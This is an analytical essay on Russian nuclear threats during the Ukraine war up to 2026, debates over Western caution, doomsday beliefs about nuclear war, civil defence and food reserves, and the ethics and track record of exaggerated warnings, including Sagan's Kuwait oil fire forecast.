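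Russian doctrine at the time allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state" was in danger. *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) argues that Russia seemed to be using the annexation to present the loss of these regions as such a danger. Russia's argument was weak because hardly any country recognised the annexation and Russia could always have saved itself by withdrawing.

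American officials nevertheless took the danger seriously. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said that Ukrainian success could make Russia "feel backed into a corner", according to Kyiv Post's *Backed Into a Corner*. On 6 October Biden said that the world had not faced "the prospect of Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis, and that Putin was "not joking". *Deter and Divide* (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023) quotes him as saying that Putin might turn to nuclear weapons because his army was doing badly. In *War* (2024), the journalist Bob Woodward reported that new intelligence had led the White House to put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 percent. William Burns, the CIA director at the time, said in 2024 that the risk had been real.

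Other specialists were much less alarmed. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, wrote that October in *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat* (Podvig 2022) that such a strike was not yet a threat. When newspapers reported that a convoy of nuclear weapons was on its way to Ukraine, Lewis and Stein (2022) dismissed the reports in *Another Crazy Train*, an arms control podcast, as bad analysis that grossly exaggerated the danger.

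The American government warned Russia several times. According to Woodward, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, by telephone that the United States knew Russia was considering using tactical nuclear weapons, and that it would reconsider the limits on its own role in Ukraine if Russia used them. Lavikainen, a Finnish analyst, notes that Washington told Moscow it would respond to nuclear use but left the response vague in public. Minic adds that the United States, Britain and France threatened conventional retaliation against Russian forces in Ukraine. This was easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation because the West could carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

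In another call that October, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, asked the Russian chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, what would lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Gerasimov named a threat to the regime, an attack with weapons of mass destruction, and "catastrophic battlefield losses". Milley replied that none of these would happen. Because Russia had the reserves to recover from even a terrible defeat, Minic suspects that Gerasimov was misleading Milley to limit Ukraine's ambitions and Western aid. If so, Milley's answer gave Gerasimov some of what he wanted. Asking was still sensible if Milley thought there was a real chance of nuclear use.

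Countries friendlier to Russia objected too. Podvig describes growing pressure through 2022, from a United Nations vote deploring Putin's alert to public statements that autumn by the leaders of China, India and Germany. On 4 November, during a visit by the German chancellor, President Xi Jinping spoke against the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Later that month in Bali, the G20, which includes Russia, China and India, declared that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". Russia's government affirmed in a statement that it was bound by its doctrine, which "does not admit of expansive interpretation".

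Ukraine acted as if Russia's threat over the annexed land were empty. It retook the town of Lyman on 1 October, the day after the annexation. Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, called for Russia to use a low-yield nuclear weapon, but Russia did not. On 27 October Putin said that a nuclear strike in Ukraine would be of no use to Russia, and in November his army abandoned the city of Kherson. Giles notes in his Chatham House paper that Russia did not maintain its early claim that it would treat an attack on the annexed regions as an attack on Russia itself.

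### Why Russia held back

*We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, an article on the crisis, reports that Perkovich examined every Russian nuclear threat of the war and rated only this one urgent. Minic believes that Russia never intended to use the weapons at all. He notes that it took none of the physical steps that Russian military theory recommends to make a threat convincing, such as testing a nuclear weapon or moving warheads out of central storage. But the absence of these steps shows only that Russia had not begun open preparations. Putin could have considered a strike and rejected it, or put off deciding until he saw what happened at Kherson.

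The effect of the foreign objections is also hard to assess. Putin played down nuclear use a week before Xi's public statement and almost three weeks before the Bali declaration, so neither can explain his change of tone, though China or India could have objected earlier in private. The danger may instead have passed because the Russian troops at Kherson escaped across the Dnipro river. American officials had worried most about the collapse of a large Russian force.

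Only Russian records could show which of these explanations is right. If the American warnings stopped Putin, the records should contain some trace of an option discussed before the calls and dropped afterwards. If Minic is right, they should contain no such option, or only the routine plans that every nuclear-armed state keeps. They might also show that Putin had decided to use a nuclear weapon if the army was trapped, in which case the orderly retreat prevented it. Until historians can read them, nobody can know whether Woodward's 50 percent was a good estimate or a serious overestimate, because non-use is compatible with both.

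### Lost fear and Karaganov's remedy

Russian military writers soon complained that nobody believed the threats. In 2024 four of them wrote that Russia had answered "not a single provocation" and had let the West get "eight to ten steps" ahead. They mocked Russia's red lines and called for conventional strikes on the NATO intelligence systems that helped Ukraine hit targets in Russia. In July 2022 General Nogin, deputy head of the academy that trains Russia's missile forces, had recommended a surprise demonstration of nuclear strength modeled on the Cuban missile crisis.

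Putin's statements made the problem worse. He called nuclear use possible in September 2022, pointless in October, and possible again in February 2023, after Germany agreed to send tanks. This went against the advice of an older Russian text on nuclear threats, which recommended leaving them to officials and the press, keeping the president's part indirect, and never wording a threat in a way that would make it hard to back down.

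In June 2023, Sergey Karaganov, a well-known Russian foreign policy expert, argued that fear of nuclear war had kept the peace between the great powers for decades, that Western leaders had lost this fear, and that Russia had to restore it. He proposed that Russia lower its threshold for nuclear use and escalate in steps. If the West still did not back down, he wanted Russia to strike targets in several European countries. He did not expect the United States to retaliate, because he thought no sane president would sacrifice Boston for the Polish city of Poznań.

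This turns the old doubt about extended deterrence into a reason to attack. Karaganov's plan also depends on the strike terrifying American leaders who were not afraid before it. He could reply that a real explosion would frighten them even though words had not. But it might also enrage them, and the United States, Britain and France had already threatened to respond with conventional weapons, which would not immediately put Boston at risk. Russia would then have to accept a defeat or use more nuclear weapons, with no more certainty than before that its enemies would stop.

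Putin said that month that he saw no need for nuclear weapons, and in October he told Karaganov that the doctrine did not need changing. But in May 2024 he publicly commissioned Karaganov to study nuclear deterrence. Minic regards Karaganov as partly a tool for frightening the West and partly a sign of real frustration in Moscow. Karaganov later boasted that his article had worked, citing Western governments' calls to avoid escalation. But those governments had been making such calls since 2022, and after his article they allowed Ukraine to do more. Podvig notes that by 2024 even Karaganov accepted that before using a nuclear weapon, Russia would have to explain itself to what he calls the "World Majority", roughly the countries outside the West.

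### A new doctrine and a new missile

On 17 November 2024 Washington allowed Ukraine to fire American long-range missiles at targets anywhere in Russia. Two days later Russia published a new nuclear doctrine that it had been preparing since the summer. It made three important changes:

- Russia may now respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack that creates "a critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The old text required a threat to the existence of the state.
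- If a country without nuclear weapons attacks Russia with the support of a nuclear-armed state, Russia considers it a joint attack by both.
- Reliable information that a massive wave of aircraft, missiles or drones has crossed the border can now justify nuclear use.

Specialists disagree about how much the revision matters. Some have dismissed it as making no real change, while Minic sees a return to the lower threshold of around 2000, when Russia felt similarly weak. The wording supports Minic, but Russia's behaviour did not change with it. When the doctrine came out, troops from Ukraine, which has nuclear-armed supporters, had been occupying part of Russia's Kursk region with Western weapons for three months. Russia fought back with conventional forces and, later, North Korean help. The doctrine lists situations in which Russia may use nuclear weapons but does not commit Russia to using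 them.

On 21 November, after Ukraine had fired its first American missiles into Russia under the new permission, Russia launched a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik has an estimated range of 3,000 to 5,500 kilometres, enough to reach most of Europe, and can carry up to six conventional or nuclear warheads. The one fired at Dnipro had no nuclear warhead, and Russia warned the United States about half an hour before the launch. The warning made the United States less likely to mistake the launch for a nuclear attack, but it also showed Washington that Moscow was being careful.

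The Oreshnik missile was meant to fix a weakness that the war had exposed. Minic cites research that Ukraine was intercepting about 83 percent of Russian missiles on an average day. If a government tries to frighten an enemy with one nuclear explosion, the missile may be shot down, but firing many to make sure one gets through could start the larger war the government hopes to avoid. The Oreshnik is much harder to intercept. Putin said that with enough of them Russia could almost do without nuclear weapons, which suggests he also saw the missile as a way to make threats he would be more willing to carry out.

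### Did caution cost too much?

Analysts mostly agree about what the threats achieved. CNA and Minic both conclude that they helped keep NATO out of the fighting but failed to stop the flow of arms, though Minic adds that they slowed it. Podvig is more critical and thinks the weapons proved ineffective for coercion and "essentially unusable", largely because other countries objected and Russia's own doctrine left it little room. *The Long Shadow*, a study by the Washington research centre CSIS, covers only the first 18 months and draws on nearly 450 statements and events. It finds that Russia made more threats after setbacks and responded somewhat to outside pressure, which partly supports Podvig's view. But "unusable" goes too far, because Russia has never faced the loss of its whole army or of Crimea in this war, and the objections might have mattered less if it had.

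The bigger dispute is whether the West should have been so careful. In the Estonian study *For as Long as It Works*, Idarand (2025) argues that Western governments drew red lines for themselves and that Ukraine has suffered greatly as a result. Ukrainian Prism, a research group in Kyiv, likewise blames risk-averse leaders for deliberately slowing weapons deliveries. Russia used the winter of 2022 to build the defences that stopped Ukraine's offensive the following summer, so the delay may have deprived Ukraine of its best chance to recover more land. The critics also argue that concessions invite further threats. According to BusinessLIVE's *Ukraine war drives shift in Russian nuclear thinking* (2024), the International Institute for Strategic Studies asked in January 2024 whether Russia might feel free to fire a small nuclear weapon because it thought the West too timid to respond in kind.

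The best argument for caution is that arming Ukraine much faster could have destroyed Russia's belief that it could still win without escalating, while its army was at its weakest. *Escalation in the War in Ukraine*, a RAND report (Frederick, Cozad and Stark, 2023), identifies that belief as one of three reasons for Russian restraint, along with fear of NATO and worry about the reaction of China and other countries. The report considered Russian nuclear escalation highly plausible. Russia has not used nuclear weapons since, but that does not prove the report wrong, because the slow pace of arms deliveries may be one reason Russia tolerated each of them.

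How much caution was justified depends heavily on how far a nuclear war would spread. Suppose that withholding a weapon for a year would lead to 10,000 more Ukrainian deaths, and that sending it immediately might provoke a Russian nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people.

| Chance that the strike leads to a general war | Expected deaths if Russia strikes | Delay saves lives if sending the weapon raises the chance of a strike by more than |
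|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 10 points |
| 1% | 3.7 million | 0.3 points |
| 100% | 360 million | 0.003 points |

The last figure for deaths is Xia's estimate of direct deaths in a US-Russian war, and the others are invented. Two officials could agree about Putin's intentions and still disagree completely about whether to send the weapon. One who believes that any nuclear war would end civilization will find almost any delay worthwhile, and the cost of that belief falls on Ukrainians. But even a 1 percent chance of general war has a large effect, so a cautious official did not need to hold the extreme belief. (The calculation leaves out the effect of each concession on later threats, which the critics consider the main cost.)

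Neither side can prove its case from what happened. Critics would need to know how Putin would have reacted to tanks, aircraft and long-range missiles in the spring of 2022. Even Russian records may not show this, because he may never have had to think about it.

### The threats of 2026

By early 2026 many people in the West had stopped worrying about Russian threats. In April, Desyatnikov wrote in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (2026) that Russia had lost much of its ability to shape Western policy with them. The threats continued, however, and around the start of March Medvedev accused Britain and France of planning to give Ukraine nuclear weapons and promised a "symmetrical response" (Real Clear Defense, *Escalation Without Detonation*, 2026).

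Loss and Westgaard (2026) report in *The Bear With The Bomb* that in May Russia moved some of its nuclear warheads to Belarus and, from 19 to 21 May, held a nuclear exercise announced with little warning. Seven months earlier, Minic had listed moving warheads out of storage among the steps that would strongly suggest an intention to use them. But Matlé and Rácz (2026), in *Russia's Nuclear Signaling in 2026 and Implications for European Security*, judged the risk that the exercise was a cover for a nuclear attack relatively low from the start, and connected the exercise with Russian setbacks in the war. Russia also advertised the exercise, and Putin took part by video, which suggests that he meant it to frighten. Moving the warheads is still more serious than a speech, because Russia can now use them from Belarus at shorter notice.

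In *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats*, Stulberg (2026) argued in July that people had become too confident that the threats were empty. Ukrainian drones and missiles were reaching deep into Russia and had hit bombers that carry nuclear weapons. A series of small attacks could make Russian leaders fear that their deterrent would not survive, or lead to unplanned escalation. Even someone who thinks the threats of 2022 were a bluff therefore has reason to treat those of 2026 as a new problem.

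On 1 October Putin said that the world was living through a dangerous moment and had to make sure nobody ever used weapons of mass destruction, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk* (2026). A few days later, Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) concluded that he did not want a nuclear war but was raising the threat of one to bully and coerce.

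On 23 November, Medvedev wrote in a Russian law journal that Ukraine and NATO had "already created situations" in which Russia considers a nuclear strike possible. Four days earlier, Putin had joined Trump and Xi in declaring that a nuclear war must never be fought. Medvedev also wrote that Russia had not yet seen a direct need for nuclear weapons, so his article was less of an announcement than the headline of Sanders (2026), *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, made it sound. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks he was trying to get Western governments to stop Ukraine's strikes on Russia, according to *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари дронами* (2026).

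Three days later a Russian diplomat, Dmitry Polyansky, said in Vienna that NATO exercises were rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war". He also accused NATO countries of helping to attack Russian ships in the Baltic Sea, where a Ukrainian drone had just hit a cargo vessel. The day before, Trump's envoy Jared Kushner had said that Putin had assured American negotiators he did not intend to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO* (Lemon, 2026) reports both men's remarks. The assurance is weak evidence, since Putin would have had reason to give it whatever he intended. But the November threats also look weak by Perkovich's tests. Neither Medvedev nor Polyansky can order a launch, neither set a clear condition or deadline, and nobody has reported secret preparations.

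## What the belief costs outside a crisis

Even when nobody is making threats, the belief that nuclear war would end the world can influence whether people join a protest, store food, pay for more weapons or trust the next warning. Brian Martin argued in 1982 that the belief was harming the peace movement, where it was especially common.

### Martin on doomsday beliefs

In *Critique of nuclear extinction*, Martin (1982) estimated that a major nuclear war would directly kill 400 to 450 million people, and that hunger and epidemics might kill up to several hundred million more. By his estimate, about nine-tenths of humanity would survive. He wrote before the first nuclear winter study, so he left out most of the famine that Xia's team later calculated. His figure for direct deaths is close to theirs.

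Martin blamed part of the exaggeration on bad arithmetic. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly ten people for every tonne of explosive power. At that rate, 6,500 megatons would kill 65 billion people, more than twelve times the world's population in 1982. He compared this to saying that the oceans hold enough water to drown everyone twelve times. The Hiroshima rate can't be scaled up this way, because a bomb a thousand times as powerful could not have killed more people than lived in the city.

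Most of Martin's twelve explanations for the belief are psychological. People who have done nothing about nuclear weapons can excuse themselves by believing that nothing would help. The death of everyone may be easier to contemplate than dying while others live on. Campaigners who get no response may exaggerate the threat. People in rich Western countries, where most of the bombs would fall, may mistake the end of their own societies for the end of the world. Martin also thought that fear of ultimate disaster made people reluctant to challenge their governments, in case the upheaval started a war.

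Martin acknowledged that readers might dispute most of these explanations, and he gave little evidence for them. To support the claim about inaction, he cited experiments in which strong warnings, for example about smoking, changed behaviour less than mild ones did. Later research mostly suggests the opposite. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, mostly about health, and found that the messages generally worked, especially when they also told people what they could do. A person has more control over quitting smoking than over preventing a war, but events in 1982 did not fit Martin's claim well either. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, which warned of human extinction, was widely read that year, and in June hundreds of thousands of people marched against nuclear weapons in New York.

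Martin's complaint about planning has held up better. He imagined a nuclear war in the Middle East that killed a few hundred thousand people. The superpowers would go on alert, governments would declare emergencies and arrest dissidents, and normal politics might not return for years. Activists who expected a nuclear war to kill everyone would have no plan for resisting emergency rule or preventing the next war. Martin thought that insisting a limited war was impossible had no influence on generals and pushed the public towards resignation. The activists may have been right that a small nuclear war would probably grow, but they would still need a plan in case it didn't.

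### Pittock's reply

Barrie Pittock, an Australian atmospheric scientist who also wanted disarmament, thought Martin had misjudged both the danger and the public. In *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"* (1984), he wrote that most people already felt helpless. He argued that to act, they needed to feel threatened or angry, and they also needed hope, which the peace movement had to provide. He accused Martin of biasing the evidence to fit a theory about motivation, and noted that Schell had never called extinction certain but had argued that the mere possibility mattered.

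Pittock's combination of fear and hope fits Tannenbaum's findings well, but his science was less secure. He expected the tropics to stay below freezing for months, which is colder than later models generally predict.

Martin answered that governments already knew nuclear war was dangerous, so telling them that it might cause extinction would not change their policies. The Australian government had accepted that such a war might destroy the world and still wanted to keep its American military bases. Martin wrote in a later article that the government even used nuclear winter to defend the bases, arguing that if everyone would suffer anyway, Australia had nothing to gain by removing them to become less of a target. He also warned that if scientists later lowered their estimates, this would undermine a campaign built on extinction. He thought it safer to rely on the certainty that many millions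 would die.

The Australian example shows that people can use the same belief to defend opposite policies. Fear may still move governments, as it probably did when it helped bring Reagan and Gorbachev to their arms talks. Pittock was mainly concerned with getting people to act, while Martin was concerned with what they should do once they had decided to act. Exaggeration might help persuade people to act but also lead them to choose worse actions.

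### Who preparation could save

If a nuclear war would kill everyone, there is no point in building shelters or storing food. The expected number of lives that preparation saves each year is

p × v × N

where p is the yearly chance of nuclear war, v is the chance that the war leaves people whom preparation can help, and N is the number it would then save. With Hellman's estimate of 1 percent for p, and with v at 50 percent and N at 100 million, preparation saves an expected 500,000 lives a year. Someone who believes that any nuclear war would end the world sets v at zero and saves nobody.

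A shelter can protect many people downwind of a nuclear explosion, though not those close to it. By a common rule of thumb, radiation from fallout drops to a tenth of its initial level after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. People who know this can save themselves by staying deep inside a large building for a few days, but those who think the radiation will kill them whatever they do may go outside when it is strongest.

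Stored food could save many more people. Pittock doubted that anyone could store enough grain to feed two billion people for a year or two. An adult who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day needs about 220 kilograms of grain a year.

| War in Xia's study | People without food | Grain to feed them for a year (million tonnes) | Share of a normal world harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest | 255 million | 56 | 2% |
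| India–Pakistan, largest | 2.5 billion | 550 | 18% |
| US and allies–Russia | 5.3 billion | 1,160 | 39% |

The last column assumes a normal cereal harvest of about 3 billion tonnes. Pittock was right about the largest wars, especially since the cold could last several years. Buying that much grain quickly would also raise prices and leave poor people hungry now. But a reserve for the smallest war is easily affordable. At $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about $14 billion, plus storage.

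Researchers have studied ways to keep producing food through longer and darker winters. Farmers could move hardy crops to warmer regions and build simple greenhouses. Coastal countries could grow seaweed, and factories could grow edible protein from microbes. Rivers and colleagues calculated in 2024 that rapid, large-scale adaptation could prevent many of the famine deaths, and potentially all of them, if countries kept trading and helped one another. In the largest war Xia studied, that could save up to 5.3 billion people.

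That figure is an upper limit. In models of the food trade, even a smaller nuclear war causes severe disruption, and in the much milder rice crisis of 2007–2008 several exporters restricted sales to protect their own people. Shortages of fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies could cut harvests by up to 70 percent, and part of that loss would add to the losses from cold. Scientists are still testing how crops grow in such dim light. Several of the researchers belong to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes this kind of preparation, and they may be inclined to optimism. Nobody has estimated how likely the necessary cooperation is, so there is no good central estimate of how many people would live.

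### Whether preparation makes war likelier

Critics of civil defence argue that it makes nuclear war look survivable and so makes leaders readier to risk one. If preparation would save a share s of the people who would otherwise die, it reduces expected deaths unless it multiplies the chance of war by more than

1 / (1 − s)

Preparation that saves 10 percent of the victims does more harm than good if it makes war more than 11 percent likelier. If it saves half of them, it would have to make war more than twice as likely to do more harm than good.

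Nobody has directly tested how much preparation changes the chance of war. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) calls for research on the question before governments change their strategy. The best indirect evidence concerns the Soviet Union's large civil defence programme. In 1978 the CIA judged that the programme would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a greater risk of nuclear attack, because they could not be confident that it would work. The CIA was judging Soviet thinking from the outside, but its conclusion fits Bundy's view that the prospect of losing even one city is enough to deter a leader.

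Civil defence may increase public fear. In 1980 the British government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that told families how to build a refuge at home from doors and sandbags. The historian E. P. Thompson responded with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew rapidly. Martin also observed that plans for civil defence or limited nuclear war tended to stir up public opposition.

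The danger also depends on who prepares and how. Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population but no nuclear weapons, so its shelters cannot make it more likely to start a nuclear war. A nuclear-armed government that suddenly evacuated its cities in a crisis might look as if it were about to attack. A permanent grain reserve would cause less alarm and would also help after a large volcanic eruption.

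### Mueller on the price of alarm

In his 2010 book *Atomic Obsession*, John Mueller argues that fear of nuclear weapons has done more harm than the weapons themselves have since 1945. One harm is wasted money. Stephen Schwartz and colleagues calculated in *Atomic Audit* (1998) that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons and related programmes between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars. If Mueller is right that the Soviet Union never intended to invade Western Europe, most of this spending was unnecessary.

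Mueller's other main charge is that efforts to stop more countries from getting the bomb have caused many deaths. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because, they said, it was developing weapons of mass destruction. The American national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had warned that the "smoking gun" might be "a mushroom cloud". Inspectors found no active nuclear programme. Iraq Body Count, a project that tallies reported deaths, recorded about 162,000 violent deaths by the end of 2011, including combatants. That is within the range of estimates for deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined. Mueller also blames the economic sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s for a great many deaths, but this part of his case has weakened because researchers have since found that Iraq's government manipulated the survey behind the most widely quoted figure, half a million dead children.

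Mueller argues persuasively that a government can kill many people trying to prevent a nuclear danger that does not exist. But the belief he attacks is broader than belief in a world-ending war. Rice warned of a single explosion, and someone who expected most of humanity to survive a nuclear war could have found the warning just as frightening. The Bush administration also had other reasons for invading, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a wish to change Iraq's government.

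Alarm does not always lead to war or to larger arsenals, either. The United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan into giving up nuclear weapons programmes without going to war. Sagan's alarm about nuclear winter led him to call for cutting nuclear arsenals by more than 90 percent. Some of the waste came from underestimating the weapons. Lynn Eden found in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that for decades American planners counted blast damage but not fire damage, and so asked for more warheads than they needed to destroy their targets.

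### Exaggerating to prevent a war

Suppose a campaigner knows nuclear war would not end civilization but says it would. Many people would forgive the lie if it lowered the yearly chance of a US-Russian war by only 0.01 percentage points, because that would save an expected 36,000 lives a year, counting only the 360 million direct deaths in Xia's estimate.

The benefit of falsely claiming that nuclear war would end the world depends on who believes it. Governments with nuclear weapons employ scientists who can check the claim, so the leaders who might order an attack are among the hardest people to deceive, while voters and allies are easier. A lie that frightens only one country may weaken it in a crisis without restraining its rival. Deceiving people also takes away decisions they have a right to make, such as whether to send weapons to Ukraine or pay for a food reserve.

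The Soviet government may have tried something like this in the 1980s. In their earlier essay, Scouras and colleagues write that Soviet officials immediately accepted nuclear winter in public and used it to attack American plans for limited nuclear war and new missiles in Europe. They infer that this was propaganda, because they find no record of a matching change in Soviet strategy or forces. Martin thought some Soviet scientists close to Gorbachev had also used nuclear winter to influence Soviet disarmament proposals, and that they seemed to emphasise the worst effects even more than Western scientists did.

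Supporters of alarm can cite *How Fear of Nuclear Winter has Helped Save the World, So Far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2022), which credits that fear with helping to prevent catastrophe, though the evidence that the fear influenced governments is thin. Even if it did help, this would not show that lying works, because Robock's team believes its warnings.

Many warnings fall between honesty and lying. Martin examined the first nuclear winter papers and found that they emphasised the worst cases. One scenario produced a severe winter with only 100 megatons, but it assumed that 1,000 bombs would burn a vast number of cities, each of just the right size. Many readers concluded that any 100-megaton war would have the same effect. A companion paper by biologists raised the possibility of human extinction in its summary and conclusion without discussing it in between. Martin thought the scientists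 were trying to show that the worst could happen, while their critics wanted to know what was most likely. Both aims are reasonable if readers can tell which one a paper has.

A lie damages trust much more than an honest mistake does. Suppose people think 80 percent of experts are honest and half of the honest experts' warnings come true. The rest exaggerate, and only a tenth of their warnings come true. People should then give a new expert's warning a 42 percent chance of being right. If that warning fails, the chance for that expert's next warning should drop to 38 percent. If they discover that the expert exaggerated on purpose, it should drop to 10 percent. If the discovery also convinces people that only half of all experts are honest, they should give a warning from any other unfamiliar expert a 30 percent chance.

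Critics of nuclear winter accused the scientists behind it of dishonesty. In 1985 Romero compared the theory to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which he presented as an earlier case of incomplete science serving a political end. The next year Russell Seitz, at Harvard, called nuclear winter a politicised conjecture that its promoters advertised as fact. Richard Turco, who helped develop the theory, responded by attacking Seitz's credentials as well as his science. According to Scouras and colleagues, the politics gave some officials an excuse to ignore the findings, although most of the scientists had stayed out of policy debates.

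### The Kuwait oil fires

On 22 January 1991, with Iraq threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Carl Sagan said on American television that the effects of such fires would be "very similar" to those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which ruined harvests in Europe and North America. He said serious suffering in South Asia "seems to be in the cards". People could check his forecast within months. His colleagues Turco and Paul Crutzen made similar forecasts, according to Discover (1992).

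Sagan was more careful in the Los Angeles Times' *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), where he wrote that smoke "might" cover 20 to 40 percent of the Northern Hemisphere and that he could not be certain how much cooling would follow. But he thought the danger to the food supply of hundreds of millions of people was likely enough that it should affect both sides' war plans. Other scientists, quoted in Roylance's *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire* (1991), said such a disaster would require fires at hundreds of wells.

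Iraqi troops then lit more than 600 fires. Two research aircraft measured the smoke over the region from 16 May to 12 June 1991, and Hobbs and Radke report the results in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Smoke might cover 20 to 40 percent of the Northern Hemisphere | No reports of significant smoke beyond the Gulf region |
| Sunlight would heat the soot and lift it high into the air | The aircraft never found smoke above about 6 kilometres |
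| Very large amounts of soot | About 3,400 tonnes a day, a twentieth of some worst-case forecasts |
| Dimming like that after Tambora, at least over South Asia | Severe dimming near the Gulf, and probably no significant global effect |
| Drought and frost might destroy Asian crops | The monsoon arrived, though rain was far below normal in part of northern India |

The smoke was paler than expected, partly because it contained salt from the oil wells. Rain and clouds probably removed it within days. Close to the fires, though, the thickest smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight. Discover reported that temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes 20 degrees Fahrenheit below normal, and that health experts expected the pollution to kill 1,000 Kuwaitis within a year.

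Other scientists had made better forecasts before the fires. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, published in *Science*, reported that the British Meteorological Office and the Livermore laboratory expected strong local cooling but little effect on global temperatures. A reader who followed several groups would have been better informed than one who had heard only Sagan.

The Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) pointed out that the failed forecast does not refute nuclear winter. The fires made less than 1 percent as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war would, and they were not intense enough to push it very high. But they gave scientists a reason to revise some numbers. Nuclear winter studies had assumed that 3 to 10 percent of burning oil would become soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6 percent in the combined plumes and 1.6 to 2.8 percent over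 burning pools of oil, which are probably more like the fires of a nuclear war.

There is no evidence that Sagan knowingly exaggerated, and he later included the forecast in a list of his own mistakes. The case is therefore better evidence about honest error than about lying. It also shows how easily uncertainty gets lost. Sagan had about two minutes on television, and Turco complained that in such interviews "all the contingencies get dropped out". *Discover* wondered whether people would still listen to climate scientists who warned about global warming. Nobody seems to have measured how much the forecast reduced public trust. Official interest in nuclear winter was already fading, mainly because the Cold War was ending.

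### When planners ignore the climate

Governments can also make the opposite mistake and treat nuclear war as less destructive than it may be. In their 2023 essay, Scouras and colleagues conclude that the United States has long deliberately ignored nuclear winter in its nuclear planning. Before 1983, the government scientists who studied the effects of nuclear weapons did not know about the danger. Congress then held hearings and ordered reports, but it lost interest and held no hearings after a new wave of studies began in 2007.

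They give two main reasons for this neglect. No country can remove the danger alone, since a rival's weapons could also cause a nuclear winter. And a government that seems more worried than its rival may lose bargaining power, which discourages it from publicising the risk. These reasons make some sense as arguments for saying little in public, but they don't justify leaving the risk out of secret war plans, where no rival would see the concern.

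A planner who ignores a nuclear strike's effect on the climate may recommend the kind of self-destructive attack Sagan warned about. Such an attack could also starve people in countries that had no part in the war, and Scouras and colleagues doubt that any military objective could justify billions of these deaths. Fear of this outcome might stop a war from starting, so denying the risk can make war both more likely and deadlier.

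Understating the effects of nuclear war could do more harm than exaggerating them, because it makes war more likely. The two errors do not cancel out, since both discourage governments from storing food. People who expect everyone to die think a reserve would be useless, and officials who ignore nuclear winter think it is unnecessary. In their later report, Scouras and colleagues propose more research on both the climate and deterrence before governments take even limited precautions. That would avoid some mistakes, but they admit that officials could use the remaining uncertainty as an excuse to keep waiting.
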